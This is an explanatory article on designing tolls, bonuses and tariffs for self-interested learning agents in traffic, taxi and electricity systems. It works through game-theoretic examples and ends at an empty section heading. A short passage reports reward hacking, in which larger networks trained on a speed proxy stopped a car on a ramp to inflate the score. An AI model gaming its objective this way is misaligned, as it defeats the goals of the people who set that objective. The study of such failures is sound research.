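# Designing incentives for self-interested learning agents in traffic, taxi and electricity systems

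## Why self-interested learning agents make shared systems inefficient

Incentive design for learning agents is the study of how a planner can change what people or computer programs earn or pay so that their self-interested choices also serve the system they share. It draws on economics, game theory and machine learning, and is usually applied to road networks, taxi fleets and electricity grids. The planner might be a city that sets tolls, a ride-hailing company that sets commissions or a utility that sets prices. The planner can change the agents' rewards but cannot choose their actions. For example, a city can raise the toll on a road, but each driver still decides whether to take it.

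A learning agent is a person or program that adjusts its behaviour from experience to raise its own reward. Examples include a commuter who tries a back road for a week and keeps using it because it is quicker, and software that finds the cheapest hours to charge a car. Problems arise when many agents share a road or power line, because each agent's choice affects the others but its own reward does not include that effect. Economists call this uncounted harm to others an externality.

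### Two roads

The economist Arthur Pigou described the smallest example in 1920. Two roads join two towns, and a very large number of drivers have to drive from one to the other. The wide road takes 1 hour however many people use it. The narrow road takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers on it, so it takes half an hour when half the drivers choose it and an hour when all of them do.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a monograph that relates the terms of game theory to those of machine learning, works through the example. As long as anyone remains on the wide road, x is below 1 and the narrow road is quicker, so drivers keep switching until all of them are on it. Then x = 1, every trip takes an hour, and the total travel time is 1. No driver can gain by moving back, since the wide road also takes an hour. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies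 from which no agent gains by changing its own alone. When there are many drivers and each has a negligible effect on traffic, transport researchers call it a Wardrop equilibrium.

A planner who could assign drivers to roads would minimise the total travel time, which is x · x for the narrow road plus (1 − x) · 1 for the wide one. This total is lowest where its slope, 2x − 1, is zero. That happens at x = 1/2, where the total is 1/4 + 1/2 = 0.75. This split is the social optimum, the joint behaviour with the lowest total cost. The price of anarchy is the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the cost of the social optimum, here 1/0.75, or 4/3.

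Nobody is slower at the optimum than at the equilibrium, since the half on the wide road still need an hour and the other half need thirty minutes. But the optimum does not last when drivers choose freely, because anyone on the wide road can save half an hour by switching. Total time on the narrow road is x², so an extra driver raises it at the rate 2x. Half of this increase is the driver's own travel time, x, and the rest is the delay to everyone already there, which no driver has a reason to count.

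### A new road that slows everyone

Pigou's drivers are no worse off than if the narrow road did not exist. But in 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road can make drivers worse off. Suppose one unit of traffic travels from a start to a finish by one of two routes. On the route through junction A, the first leg takes time x, where x is the share of traffic using it, and the second always takes 1. The route through junction B has the same legs in the opposite order. Traffic splits evenly between the routes, and every trip takes 1/2 + 1 = 1.5.

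If a free, instantaneous link is added from A to B, a driver can take the congestible leg to A, cross over, and take the congestible leg out of B. Neither of those legs can take longer than 1, so the new route is never slower than the old ones, and all the traffic moves onto it. Both congestible legs are then full, and every trip takes 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. Going back to an old route would also take 2, so no driver gains by switching. The social optimum is still 1.5, because a planner would leave the link empty.

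*Hierarchical Traffic Networks* (2026) reviews later research on Braess's paradox, including a 2006 proof by Gregory Valiant and Tim Roughgarden that the paradox is likely to occur in a natural model of random networks. It also occurs with ride-hailing fleets. In *A Markovian Traffic Equilibrium Model for Ride-Hailing* (2026), adding a link with zero travel time to a small simulated network lowered average speeds, raised operating costs and cut profits. Giving self-interested agents more options can therefore make the outcome worse, even when every agent uses those options well.

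### Why better learning does not close the gap

A better navigation app would not remove the inefficiency in these examples, because it arises even when drivers choose well for themselves. Both examples are congestion games, in which the cost of each resource depends only on how many agents use it. Such games are potential games, meaning that one shared function falls exactly when any agent lowers its own cost. For Pigou's roads the function is x²/2 + (1 − x), where x is the share of drivers on the narrow road. It falls steadily from 0.625 at the half split to 0.5 when everyone is on the narrow road. Total travel time is x² + (1 − x), which is lowest at the half split. Drivers who keep improving their own trips lower the first function until they are all on the narrow road, and faster learning gets them there sooner.

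Learning rules are usually judged by regret, which for a driver is the difference between her average travel time and the average she would have had on the best single route in hindsight. A no-regret learner is an agent whose average regret is zero or less in the long run. Blum, Even-Dar and Ligett (2010) proved in *Routing Without Regret* that if every driver in a large population uses a no-regret rule, then on most days most drivers take a route that is nearly as quick as the best one available to them, so traffic approaches the selfish equilibrium. The drivers need not use the same rule or see the delays on roads they did not take, but the proof requires a limit on how steeply delay rises with traffic.

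*Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* (Fudenberg and He, 2026) studies travellers who learn only from their own trips and who may care more or less about future trips. Route B always takes 1/2. Route A takes 1 with probability x, the share of people on it, and otherwise takes no time. Newcomers believe that A is slow three times out of four. If they care little about the future, they never try A, everyone takes B, and total travel time is 1/2. If they are very patient, they experiment, learn how often A is slow, and the share on A approaches 1/2. Total travel time then approaches 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, so learning saves the travellers no time overall. The best share on A is one quarter, which gives a total of 7/16.

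What theory does offer is a ceiling on the damage. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, calls a game (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every two joint choices s and s\*,

Σᵢ Cᵢ(sᵢ\*, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λ · C(s\*) + μ · C(s).

Suppose that Σᵢ Cᵢ(s\*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λ · C(s\*) + μ · C(s) for every outcome s, where s\* is the social optimum, Cᵢ is agent i's cost and C is the total. The left side adds up the cost each agent would have if it alone switched to its part in s\* while the others stayed at s. If s is a Nash equilibrium, no agent gains by switching alone, so C(s) is at most the left side. Rearranging gives C(s) ≤ λ/(1 − μ) · C(s\*), provided that μ is below 1.

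The same argument works even if the agents never reach an equilibrium. Regret compares an agent's performance with that of each fixed action, including always playing its part in the optimum, so a no-regret learner does at least as well on average as if it had always played that part. Therefore, if the game is smooth and every agent's average regret goes to zero, the average total cost over time is at most λ/(1 − μ) times the optimal cost, plus an error that goes to zero.

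*Learning in Games* (2016) lists the constants λ and μ for roads whose delay is a straight line, a·x + b, with a and b non-negative. With very many drivers, each a negligible share of traffic, λ = 1 and μ = 1/4, so selfish routing causes at most 4/3 of the lowest possible total delay. With a finite number of agents, λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, and the bound rises to 5/2. Pigou's example reaches the 4/3 bound exactly, because at the selfish outcome the left side of the inequality is 1 and the right side is 0.75 + 0.25 = 1.

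The bound is useful, but it still allows considerable inefficiency. Roughgarden gives a game with four agents and six resources, where the cost of using a resource equals the number of agents using it. If each agent takes a different resource, each has a cost of 1. But the agents can also cycle forever through arrangements in each of which two agents share a resource, giving each agent an average cost of 3/2. None of them has any regret, because always choosing the same resource would also have averaged 3/2, whichever resource it was.

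Both conditions can fail. Some games, such as those in which agents build a network link by link, are not smooth for any finite constants, and agents that react strongly to each day's delays need not have vanishing regret. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) proved in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* that such reactions can make traffic chaotic and far more inefficient than the usual bounds allow. They also proved that, with a finite number of agents, inefficiency has no upper bound if a or b may be negative, even if every actual delay stays positive. Anyone who fits delay lines to traffic counts should therefore probably check the signs of a and b.

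Garrido-Merchán suggests that practitioners compute the price of anarchy before blaming the learning algorithm. If independent learners fall short of a central planner by that ratio, the rewards explain the shortfall, and only a larger one points to a fault in the learning.

### Charging for the delay

The gap arises because drivers do not bear the delay they cause others, so the direct remedy is to charge them for it. On Pigou's narrow road, each driver's charge would be x, equal to that delay. A driver there then faces x in time plus x in money, or 2x in total, against 1 on the wide road. Drivers switch until 2x = 1, which puts half of them on each road and reduces total travel time to 0.75. A charge equal to the externality is called a marginal-cost toll, or Pigouvian toll.

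A flat charge of 1/2 gives the same split, but the planner has to know the efficient traffic level beforehand to set it. In the example with the pessimistic travellers, a flat toll of 1/4 on route A leads patient learners to the efficient share. It has no effect on impatient learners, who avoid A even without the toll. A planner who does not know how delay depends on traffic has to find the charge by adjusting it as drivers respond.

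With the toll in place, every driver still bears a cost of 1 in time and money combined. The planner collects 1/2 from half the drivers, or 1/4 in all, which equals the time saved. The drivers are better off only if the planner returns the money to them in some form.

### Taxis and electricity

Road traffic is easier to model because one day's trip hardly affects the next. In many other systems, today's choices change tomorrow's conditions. The standard model for these is a Markov game, in which several agents act repeatedly in a shared state that their joint actions change. *Coordinating the Crowd* (Mguni, Sison and colleagues, 2019) defines a Markov game by a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward for each agent that depends on the state and on everyone's actions. Each agent follows a strategy that maps states to actions,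 and tries to maximize the expected sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards usually counting for less. As before, in a Nash equilibrium no agent can raise its own expected sum by changing its strategy alone.

In a taxi fleet, the state includes where the cars and passengers are. Mguni and colleagues describe freelance drivers who cluster in the regions they prefer, so the spread of taxis does not match the spread of customers. As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 drivers choose between a centre with 70 passengers who pay 20 each and a suburb with 30 passengers who pay 10 each. If all the drivers go to the centre, they share 1,400 in fares. Each expects 14, which is more than the 10 they could earn in the suburb, so they stay. This leaves 30 drivers idle and 30 suburban passengers waiting. Moving 30 drivers to the suburb would raise total fares to 1,700. A driver who joins a centre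 that already has enough taxis adds no fares and reduces other drivers' income, just as one more car on the narrow road slows other drivers.

The same happens with electricity in the evening, when households come home and switch on ovens, heaters and car chargers at the same time. On a flat tariff, a household pays the same for a unit of power at six in the evening as at three in the morning, so its bill doesn't reflect the strain it adds to the peak. Mguni and colleagues mention demand spikes that overwhelm supply.

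### AI agents that share a resource

An alternative to changing the rewards is to have a single agent decide for everyone. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared this arrangement with giving each user a separate agent, using AI agents built on five current language models. Its 77 scenarios covered four settings: a shared computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, and a queue for merging code before a deadline. The teams of separate agents did worse in all four. With the computing budget, a single agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible value, compared with 30% for a team whose members could message one another and 7% for a team without messages.

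These agents were following users' requests, not learning from rewards, and much of the shortfall seems to come from inaction rather than rivalry. As teams sharing the budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the proportion of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. The study is therefore stronger evidence that separate agents coordinate badly over a shared resource than that Pigou's mechanism explains their behavior. In the clinic, three extra instructions about booking urgent patients raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%, without changing what the agents stood to gain.

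## Stating the designer's problem

The toll on Pigou's narrow road was easy to find because the aim was clear and the drivers' response was simple to work out. Neither is usually true of a taxi fleet or a power network. So before choosing a method, the incentive designer (the city, platform or utility that sets the incentive) has to write down what it wants, what it will spend and how it expects the agents to respond. Mguni and colleagues combine these in one problem:

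choose w to maximise E[R(w, π) − λ · Ψ(w, π)],

subject to π being a Nash equilibrium of the game in which each agent i receives Rᵢ + Θ(w).

Rᵢ is the agent's own reward, which the designer cannot change. Θ is the reward modifier, the amount the designer adds to Rᵢ, and w is the number or list of numbers that determines Θ. π is the set of all the agents' strategies. R is the designer's own score. Ψ is the sum of Θ over all agents and all periods, so it is positive when the designer pays out more than it collects. The weight λ sets how much each unit paid out counts against the score, and E is the average over chance events, such as where passengers appear.

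| Symbol | Road toll | Taxi bonus | Evening electricity surcharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rᵢ | minus the driver's travel time | the driver's fares | the value of using power, minus the ordinary bill |
| w | the toll per trip | the bonus for working in the suburb | the extra price per unit from 5 to 8 p.m. |
| Θ(w) | −w on the tolled road, 0 elsewhere | +w in the suburb, 0 elsewhere | −w times the units used from 5 to 8 p.m. |
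| π | which road each driver takes | where each driver waits | when each household runs its appliances |
| Ψ | minus the tolls collected | the bonuses paid | minus the surcharges collected |
| R | minus total travel time | total fares | minus the evening peak |

This is a bilevel problem because the designer can score a value of w only after the agents have responded to it. Game theorists call it a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and followers respond. The problem is hard because the designer picks w but not π. A small change in w can make many agents change their behavior at once, so the score can jump, and good values of w may lie far apart with bad ones in between.

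The taxi example from the previous section shows what λ does. Without an incentive, all 100 drivers compete for 70 fares of 20 in the centre, a total of 1,400, and ignore 30 fares of 10 in the suburb. A bonus of 10 for working in the suburb moves 30 drivers there, since they then earn 10 + 10, the same as a driver in the centre. Fares rise to 1,700 and the bonuses cost 300. With λ = 0 the cost of the bonuses doesn't count, so this is the best result. With λ = 1 the platform's score is 1,700 − 300 = 1,400, the same as with no incentive. A bonus of about 6.7 gives a higher score of about 1,453, because it moves about 16 drivers, raising fares to about 1,560 at a cost of about 107.

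*Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (Wei, Han and Fu, 2026) studies a simpler case, in which no agent's choice affects any other agent and only the designer cares about the combined result. The equilibrium condition then splits into a separate problem for each agent. Households on a posted tariff come close to this case, since one household's bill does not depend on when the neighbours cook. The paper's penalty also differs from λΨ because it depends on the payments the designer offers, not on those the agents collect, so a bonus that nobody takes up still adds to the penalty.

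### Budget balance

Some designers have a firm budget instead of a penalty on spending. An incentive is budget balanced if the designer pays out no more than it collects, that is, if Ψ(w, π) ≤ 0.

Because Ψ depends on π, the designer has to check the condition at the new equilibrium. Suppose a utility adds 0.10 to the price of each evening unit and takes 0.05 off each night unit. If customers use 2,000 evening units and 4,000 night units, it collects 200 and pays out 200. But the tariff is meant to move demand, and once 500 units have moved from evening to night, the utility collects 150 and pays out 225. Even a tariff that balances in total can leave some households worse off.

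### Welfare and trajectory targets

The designer has more freedom in choosing R than in choosing any other part of the problem. R can be a welfare target, which scores the designer by the agents' own returns, usually their sum. For example, a city that wants to cut total travel time has a welfare target. A designer who cares most about the worst-off agent can use the lowest return instead.

The designer also has to decide whether those returns include the incentive. Mguni and colleagues add up the modified returns, in which a toll counts as a loss to the driver who pays it. On Pigou's roads with λ = 0, every flat toll between 0 and 1 therefore scores the same as no toll, because each driver still bears a cost of 1 in time and money combined. With λ = 1, the formula adds the collected tolls back, so the score becomes minus the total travel time, which is highest at a toll of 1/2. The tolls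 subtracted and the tolls added back cancel exactly only if agents do not discount later rewards, so it is probably simpler to leave payments out of the returns.

A trajectory target scores the designer by the path the system takes, such as where the taxis are each hour or how much power a district draws. To match taxis to demand, Mguni and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of shares is from another. If P(z) is the share of taxis in zone z and Q(z) is the share of passengers there, then

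KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(z) · ln(P(z)/Q(z)), summed over the zones.

The result is zero when the shares match in every zone and positive otherwise. With all the drivers in the centre and the passengers split 70 to 30, it is ln(1/0.7), or 0.36. With 84 drivers in the centre and 16 in the suburb it is 0.84 · ln(0.84/0.7) + 0.16 · ln(0.16/0.3), or 0.05. With 70 and 30 it is zero. The designer's score is minus the sum of these values over time. (Mguni and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign, which a designer who maximises needs.)

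The divergence depends on the order of P and Q. One taxi in a zone with no predicted passengers makes it infinite, while leaving every suburban passenger without a taxi adds only 0.36. Swapping P and Q makes the divergence infinite for the unserved suburb and finite for the idle taxi, which may suit a designer who worries more about stranded passengers than idle drivers.

A welfare target suits a designer who wants to make the agents better off and knows their rewards well enough to add them up. A trajectory target suits a designer who can observe the result it wants but not the agents' returns, or whose aim the agents don't share. For example, an electric utility can measure the load on a transformer without knowing how much each household minds eating dinner late.

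### How a target misleads

The KL target depends only on shares, not on the number of taxis or the value of a trip. Suppose that only 50 drivers are working, with the same 100 passengers. If they all wait in the centre, each finds a passenger and fares total 1,000. The KL score is best with 35 drivers in the centre and 15 in the suburb, so a designer with this target would pay drivers to split up this way, even though total fares would fall to 850.

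Xu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Surge Maps for Supply Rebalancing with Downstream Matching*, draw a similar conclusion about the maps on which ride-hailing platforms show drivers the bonus in each zone. They argue that a bonus is justified only if the extra drivers produce matches worth more than the payments, including payments to drivers who would have found a passenger anyway, so a local shortage of drivers is not reason enough. In their model, extra drivers can raise profit even where the platform already serves all demand and a shortage target would give no reason to attract them, because they make higher-value matches possible.

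Counting only fares or passengers served has the opposite fault. Jusup, Pásztor and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Ride-Sourcing Vehicle Rebalancing with Service Accessibility Guarantee*, point out that pursuing these targets usually sends empty cars to busy areas. They keep passengers served as the target but add a constraint that guarantees a minimum level of access across the city. They measure access only by where vacant cars are, because occupied cars cannot pick up anyone else, and only in residential zones, because places such as rivers have no demand for taxis. Their cars obey the platform, so they do not have to solve the incentive problem, but a designer who pays drivers could add the same constraint.

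A target can also fail only once the optimiser is good enough to exploit it. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained neural networks to drive a simulated car from a ramp onto a busy highway. They wanted short commutes but rewarded average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp, so that the much more numerous cars on the highway never had to brake. Average speed rose, but so did the average commute. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses the same example and adds that the commute times of the cars stuck on the ramp grow without limit.

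Pan and colleagues tried four faulty traffic targets, and three of them made the true result worse. One measured speed only near the merge, which they compare to a city that monitors only its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. In most of their experiments, on traffic and other subjects, the faulty and true scores were strongly correlated, so checking that the two usually move together is not enough. Their program drove the car and did not pay other drivers, but a designer's search also exploits whatever target it is given, and a better search probably finds such loopholes sooner.

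### Shaping that leaves the equilibria alone

Sometimes agents learn slowly because rewards come long after the choices that earned them. Researchers then add smaller rewards along the way, which they call reward shaping. If the designer attaches a number Φᵢ(s) to each state s and, whenever the state changes from s to s′, pays agent i

Fᵢ(s, s′) = γ · Φᵢ(s′) − Φᵢ(s),

the shaping is potential-based. Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward for each period of delay. Φ is not the shared function of a potential game, which depends on the agents' choices. Garrido-Merchán warns that people regularly confuse the two.

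Over a path through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted payments add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀).

Every term after the first Φ(s₀) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel in a telescoping sum. The remaining term depends only on the starting state, which no strategy can change. Each agent's return therefore shifts by the same amount whatever it does, so a change of strategy that would not have raised its return before still would not.

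The bonus is in effect a loan that the driver repays in full, after discounting. Suppose that γ = 0.9, that Φ is 10 in the suburb and 0 in the centre, and that a driver starts in the centre. The driver gains 9 on entering the suburb, loses 1 in each further period there, and loses 10 on leaving. A driver who leaves after one period gets 9 − 0.9 · 10 = 0, and one who stays for good gets 9 − (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0. An ordinary bonus or toll can change the equilibrium because it is not repaid in this way.

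Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that this form leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged with any number of agents. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, also proved the converse, that any other payment that depends only on the two states may change the equilibria of some game. They require Φ to be zero in any state that ends the game, because otherwise the sum includes a term for the final state, which agents can affect.

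Shaping can still affect which equilibrium the agents reach, because it changes what they try while learning. Devlin and Kudenko tested this with two agents. The first agent chooses between a safe branch worth 9 and a risky branch, where the agents gain 10 if they then pick the same action and lose 10 if they do not. Without shaping, the agents learned to coordinate on the 10 in 72% of cases. With potentials that favoured coordination, they did so in 100% of cases. With potentials that favoured a mismatch, they did so in 0% of cases, but they chose the safe 9 rather than the mismatch, because a mismatch is not an equilibrium. The researchers then tried ordinary bonuses, including 30 for reaching the mismatch. The agents settled on the mismatch, because it was now worth 30 − 10 = 20, more than the 10 for coordinating.

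Potential-based shaping is therefore useful when a good equilibrium already exists and agents tend to miss it. Mguni and colleagues suggest that the designer search over shaping functions to steer agents to the best equilibrium of the original game. But potential-based shaping cannot create a better equilibrium. The only equilibrium on Pigou's roads has everyone on the narrow road, and no choice of Φ will change that. Other kinds of shaping can change the equilibrium, but *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that arbitrary rewards for individual agents may encourage free-riding or make bad conventions stable.

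### When agents are indifferent

The problem as written does not always have a definite answer, because agents may have several equally good responses to the same w. Suppose a driver can earn 20 in the centre or 10 in the suburb, and the platform gains 15 if the driver goes to the suburb. The platform offers a bonus of w for going. If w is below 10, the driver stays in the centre and the platform gains nothing, while if w is above 10, the driver goes and the platform keeps 15 − w. If w is exactly 10, the driver is indifferent, and the platform keeps either 5 or nothing depending on where the driver goes.

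A strong Stackelberg solution assumes that indifferent agents do what is best for the designer, and a weak one assumes that they do what is worst. The strong solution here is a bonus of 10, which leaves the platform 5. Under the weak assumption, the platform should offer slightly more, such as 10.01, which leaves it 4.99. There is then no optimal bonus, because the platform could always keep more by offering an amount closer to 10. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) cites a theorem by von Stengel and Zamir that, in most games with one follower, the leader can get as close as it likes to its payoff in the strong solution, even if an indifferent follower does what is worst for it.

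A designer's best choice often leaves the agent indifferent, because the designer cuts the payment as far as possible. In Garrido-Merchán's two-action game, the leader gets either 3.5 or 1.5 at its best point, depending on which action the indifferent follower takes. A rounding error could also change the follower's choice, so a designer should usually add a small margin to a computed incentive. *Games in Product Form for Demand Response Modelling* (2025) describes a compromise in which an indifferent follower cooperates with probability θ. A platform that offers exactly 10 then expects 5θ, which beats the certain 4.99 from offering slightly more only if θ is above 0.998.

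A small margin is not enough when several agents have to move together. Suppose two drivers each earn 14 in the centre. In the suburb each earns 20 if both are there, because passengers then come to the taxi rank, but a lone driver earns 5. Without a bonus, both staying and both moving are equilibria. Under the strong assumption, the designer need not pay. Under the weak one, it must either offer one driver a bonus of more than 9, after which the other follows unpaid, or promise to top up a lone driver's earnings to just over 14. With the top-up promise, both drivers move, so the designer never has to pay it.

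Most methods compute the strong solution. *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (2025) explains that it is easier to find because the weak version adds what is in effect a third level, a search for the worst response. Wei and colleagues also solve the strong version, which they say fits followers who are willing to help the leader. However, *Achieving Hierarchy-Free Approximation for Bilevel Programs With Equilibrium Constraints* (2023) notes that learning agents do not necessarily settle on the equilibrium that is best for the designer. If simulated agents reach different outcomes from different starting points, the designer should judge the incentive by the worst outcome, or at least report it.

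### Matching the method to what the designer knows

The choice of method depends mostly on what the designer can find out about the agents. A designer that can only observe the agents' live responses has to learn while the incentive is in force. Wei and colleagues cite a 2020 method of this kind by Ratliff and Fiez, which adapts incentives to agents with hidden preferences.

| What the designer knows | Kind of method | Example | Main risk |
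|---|---|---|---|
| Cost functions, such as how delay rises with traffic | Calculate the externality and charge it | The charge of x on Pigou's narrow road | Errors in the cost functions lead to the wrong charge |
| A simulator of the agents and the system | Try an incentive, let simulated agents learn, and use the score to pick the next trial | Mguni and colleagues | Real agents may respond differently |
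| A differentiable model, from which the designer can calculate how a small change in the incentive affects the result | Follow the slope of the designer's score, allowing for the agents' response | Wei and colleagues | The search may stop at a solution that is only locally good |
| Only live responses | Adjust the incentive in steps and infer preferences from behaviour | Ratliff and Fiez | Real people bear the cost of bad trials |

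## Setting tolls from measured externalities

A designer who knows how delay rises with traffic and can count the cars on each road can calculate the externality and set the toll equal to it. The designer does not need to know how drivers learn, and can adjust the toll as their behaviour changes.

### The marginal-cost toll

Suppose x drivers use a road and each takes a time of ℓ(x). Their total time is x · ℓ(x), and it grows with x at the rate

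ℓ(x) + x · ℓ′(x),

where ℓ′(x) is the slope of the delay function, the extra time that one more driver costs each person on the road. The newcomer bears ℓ(x) herself and the other drivers bear x · ℓ′(x), so x · ℓ′(x) is the marginal-cost toll. On Pigou's narrow road the slope is 1 and the toll is x.

Traffic engineers often use a steeper curve from the US Bureau of Public Roads, T · (1 + 0.15 · (v/c)⁴), where T is the travel time on the empty road, v is the traffic and c is roughly the road's capacity. A road that takes 10 minutes when empty takes 11.5 minutes at v = c. The toll formula gives 4 · 0.15 · 10 = 6 minutes, so a driver who loses 1.5 minutes to congestion adds a total of 6 minutes to the other drivers' trips. If an hour is worth 20 to each of them, the toll is 2. The toll for a whole route is the sum of the tolls on its roads, so the designer can set each road's toll from that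 road's traffic alone.

A fixed toll becomes wrong when demand changes. In *Real-time Adaptive Tolling Scheme for Optimized Social Welfare in Traffic Networks*, Sharon, Hanna and colleagues (2017) add to Pigou's example a second destination, which takes 0.5 instead of 1 to reach by the wide road. The right toll on the narrow road is 0.5 when everyone is going to the original destination and 0.25 when everyone is going to the new one. Keeping the toll at 0.5 in the second case would empty the narrow road, and the average trip would take 0.5 instead of the best possible 0.4375.

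### Updating the toll

Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, keep the toll current with the rule

p(k+1) = (1 − b) · p(k) + b · e(x(k)).

Here p(k) is the toll in round k, x(k) is what the agents do in that round, and e(x(k)) is the resulting externality. The step size b is between 0 and 1, so each new toll is a weighted average of the old toll and the externality the designer just measured.

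On Pigou's roads, drivers fill the narrow road until x + p = 1, so their response to a toll is x = 1 − p. The externality is x, which is also 1 − p, and the rule becomes p(k+1) = b + (1 − 2b) · p(k). With b = 0.2 and no toll at the start, the toll climbs to 0.5:

| Day | Toll | Share on the narrow road | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.782 |
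| 4 | 0.392 | 0.608 | 0.762 |
| 5 | 0.435 | 0.565 | 0.754 |

The distance to 0.5 shrinks by 40% a day, and the toll reaches 0.49 on day 9.

With b = 1, the toll equals the previous day's externality. On the first day the toll is 0, everyone takes the narrow road, and the externality is 1. On the second day the toll is 1, nobody takes the narrow road, and the externality is 0. The toll then goes back to 0 and the cycle repeats forever. The average travel time is 1 every day, the same as without a toll, and the city never collects anything because the road is empty whenever it charges.

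In this example, the toll eventually settles for any b below 1, but a steeper delay curve lowers that limit. If the delay on the narrow road is x⁴ instead of x, the externality is 4x⁴, which equals 4 · (1 − p), and each update multiplies the toll's distance from its correct value of 0.8 by 1 − 5b. The toll then settles only if b is below 0.4. A designer who is unsure how steep the delay curves are should start with a small b.

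### Why the toll can only stop at the optimum

The process is at a fixed point when the toll p equals the externality e(x) and the behaviour x is a Nash equilibrium under that toll. Each driver's cost, in time and money, is then her own delay plus the externality. This sum is the rate at which one more driver on her route raises total travel time. At an equilibrium, drivers use only the routes where this rate is lowest. If total travel time were above its minimum, moving some drivers from a used route to one with a lower rate would reduce it. No such route exists, so total travel time is at its minimum.

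This argument gives a single answer only if the designer's total cost is strictly convex, meaning that it is bowl-shaped with one lowest point. Maheshwari and colleagues also assume that each toll leads to exactly one equilibrium, and that a small change in the toll shifts this equilibrium by at most a fixed multiple of that change. They prove that exactly one toll is then a fixed point. Any two fixed points would produce the same optimal behaviour, and each would equal the externality at that behaviour, so they would be the same toll.

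Those assumptions exclude some simple cases. If a lone taxi driver moves to the suburb only when the bonus passes 10, the driver's response changes abruptly at that point. If two drivers each want to move only if the other does, the same bonus allows two equilibria, one where both move and one where both stay.

The toll update uses only what the agents did in the latest round, not their learning rule. Drivers might move straight to the new equilibrium, choose the best reply to yesterday's traffic, or take small steps that lower their own costs. The designer doesn't need to know which, as long as the rule leads to the Nash equilibrium from any starting point when the toll is constant. Best replies meet this condition in potential games, but it fails when drivers overreact and make traffic chaotic.

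The designer needs to know the agents' costs at their current behaviour, or at least enough to work out the externality. In electricity, households' private costs cancel out of the externality if each depends only on the household's own consumption and the utility's total cost is the sum of these private costs plus a shared cost for generation and wires. The utility can then charge the slope of the shared cost without knowing any household's private cost.

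The rule does not always find the cheapest toll for drivers. Take two identical roads, each with a travel time equal to its share of the traffic. Without tolls, drivers split evenly, which is already optimal. The update still raises the toll on both roads to 0.5, although any pair of equal tolls, including zero, would give the same traffic. However, these tolls are the update's only resting point, whereas a method that follows the slope of total travel time can get stuck at a bad toll on the same roads.

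### What it takes to get there

Maheshwari and colleagues prove that tolls converge to the unique fixed point under a two-timescale update, in which incentives change much more slowly than strategies. The agents' step size, g, and the designer's, b, both shrink over time, with b shrinking faster. They must shrink slowly enough that the process doesn't stall before it reaches the fixed point, but fast enough that random disturbances average out. For example, g = 1/k^0.6 and b = 1/k^0.9 meet these conditions, where k is the round number. The toll's step is then half the size of the agents' step in round 10 and an eighth of it in round 1,000.

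This separation lets the proof treat the two processes one at a time. The toll barely moves while the agents learn, so they approach the equilibrium for the current toll. The toll can then be followed as if the agents were always at equilibrium, with

dp/dt = e(x\*(p)) − p,

where x\*(p) is the equilibrium under toll p. On Pigou's roads the right side is 1 − 2p, so the toll rises when it is below 0.5 and falls when it is above. The theorem does not cover a constant step such as b = 0.2, which works in the table because drivers respond fully each day and the delay curve is a straight line.

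Convergence is global if the process reaches the optimum from any starting point, and local if it does so only when the toll starts near the right one, behaviour starts near the equilibrium for that toll, and the steps are small enough. Maheshwari and colleagues prove global convergence for a family of aggregative games, in which each agent chooses a quantity and its cost depends on a weighted sum of the others' quantities. The designer in these games has a target quantity for each agent and wants to minimise the squared distance between the chosen quantities and the targets.

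In a hypothetical example, x₁ and x₂ are how far two households' evening electricity use is above or below its usual level. The first household's cost is x₁² + x₁x₂ + p₁x₁, where p₁ is its charge per unit, and the second household's cost has the same form. If the utility wants each household to use one unit less than usual, the right charge is 3 per unit for both. Near equilibrium, the update raises a household's charge when its use is above the target and lowers it when its use is below.

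The theorem requires the households' effects on each other to be symmetric and not too strong compared with the effect of their own use. If household 1's cost were x₁² + 3x₁x₂ + p₁x₁, raising its charge p₁ would increase its use at the new equilibrium, so the update would move the charge in the wrong direction. The global result also requires the agents' learning to stay stable far from equilibrium.

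For routing games, the proof guarantees convergence only if tolls start close enough to the optimal ones, so it may not cover a city that starts with no tolls. It also requires that every route tied for cheapest at the optimum carries some traffic. Otherwise, a tiny toll change can start traffic on an unused route, and traffic no longer responds to tolls in the smooth way the proof relies on.

Real demand also varies from day to day. Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Tolling for Inducing Socially Optimal Traffic Loads*, studied parallel roads where random numbers of drivers arrive and leave. They proved that slow toll updates eventually keep the traffic and the tolls close to the optimum.

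### Tolls that follow traffic without delay

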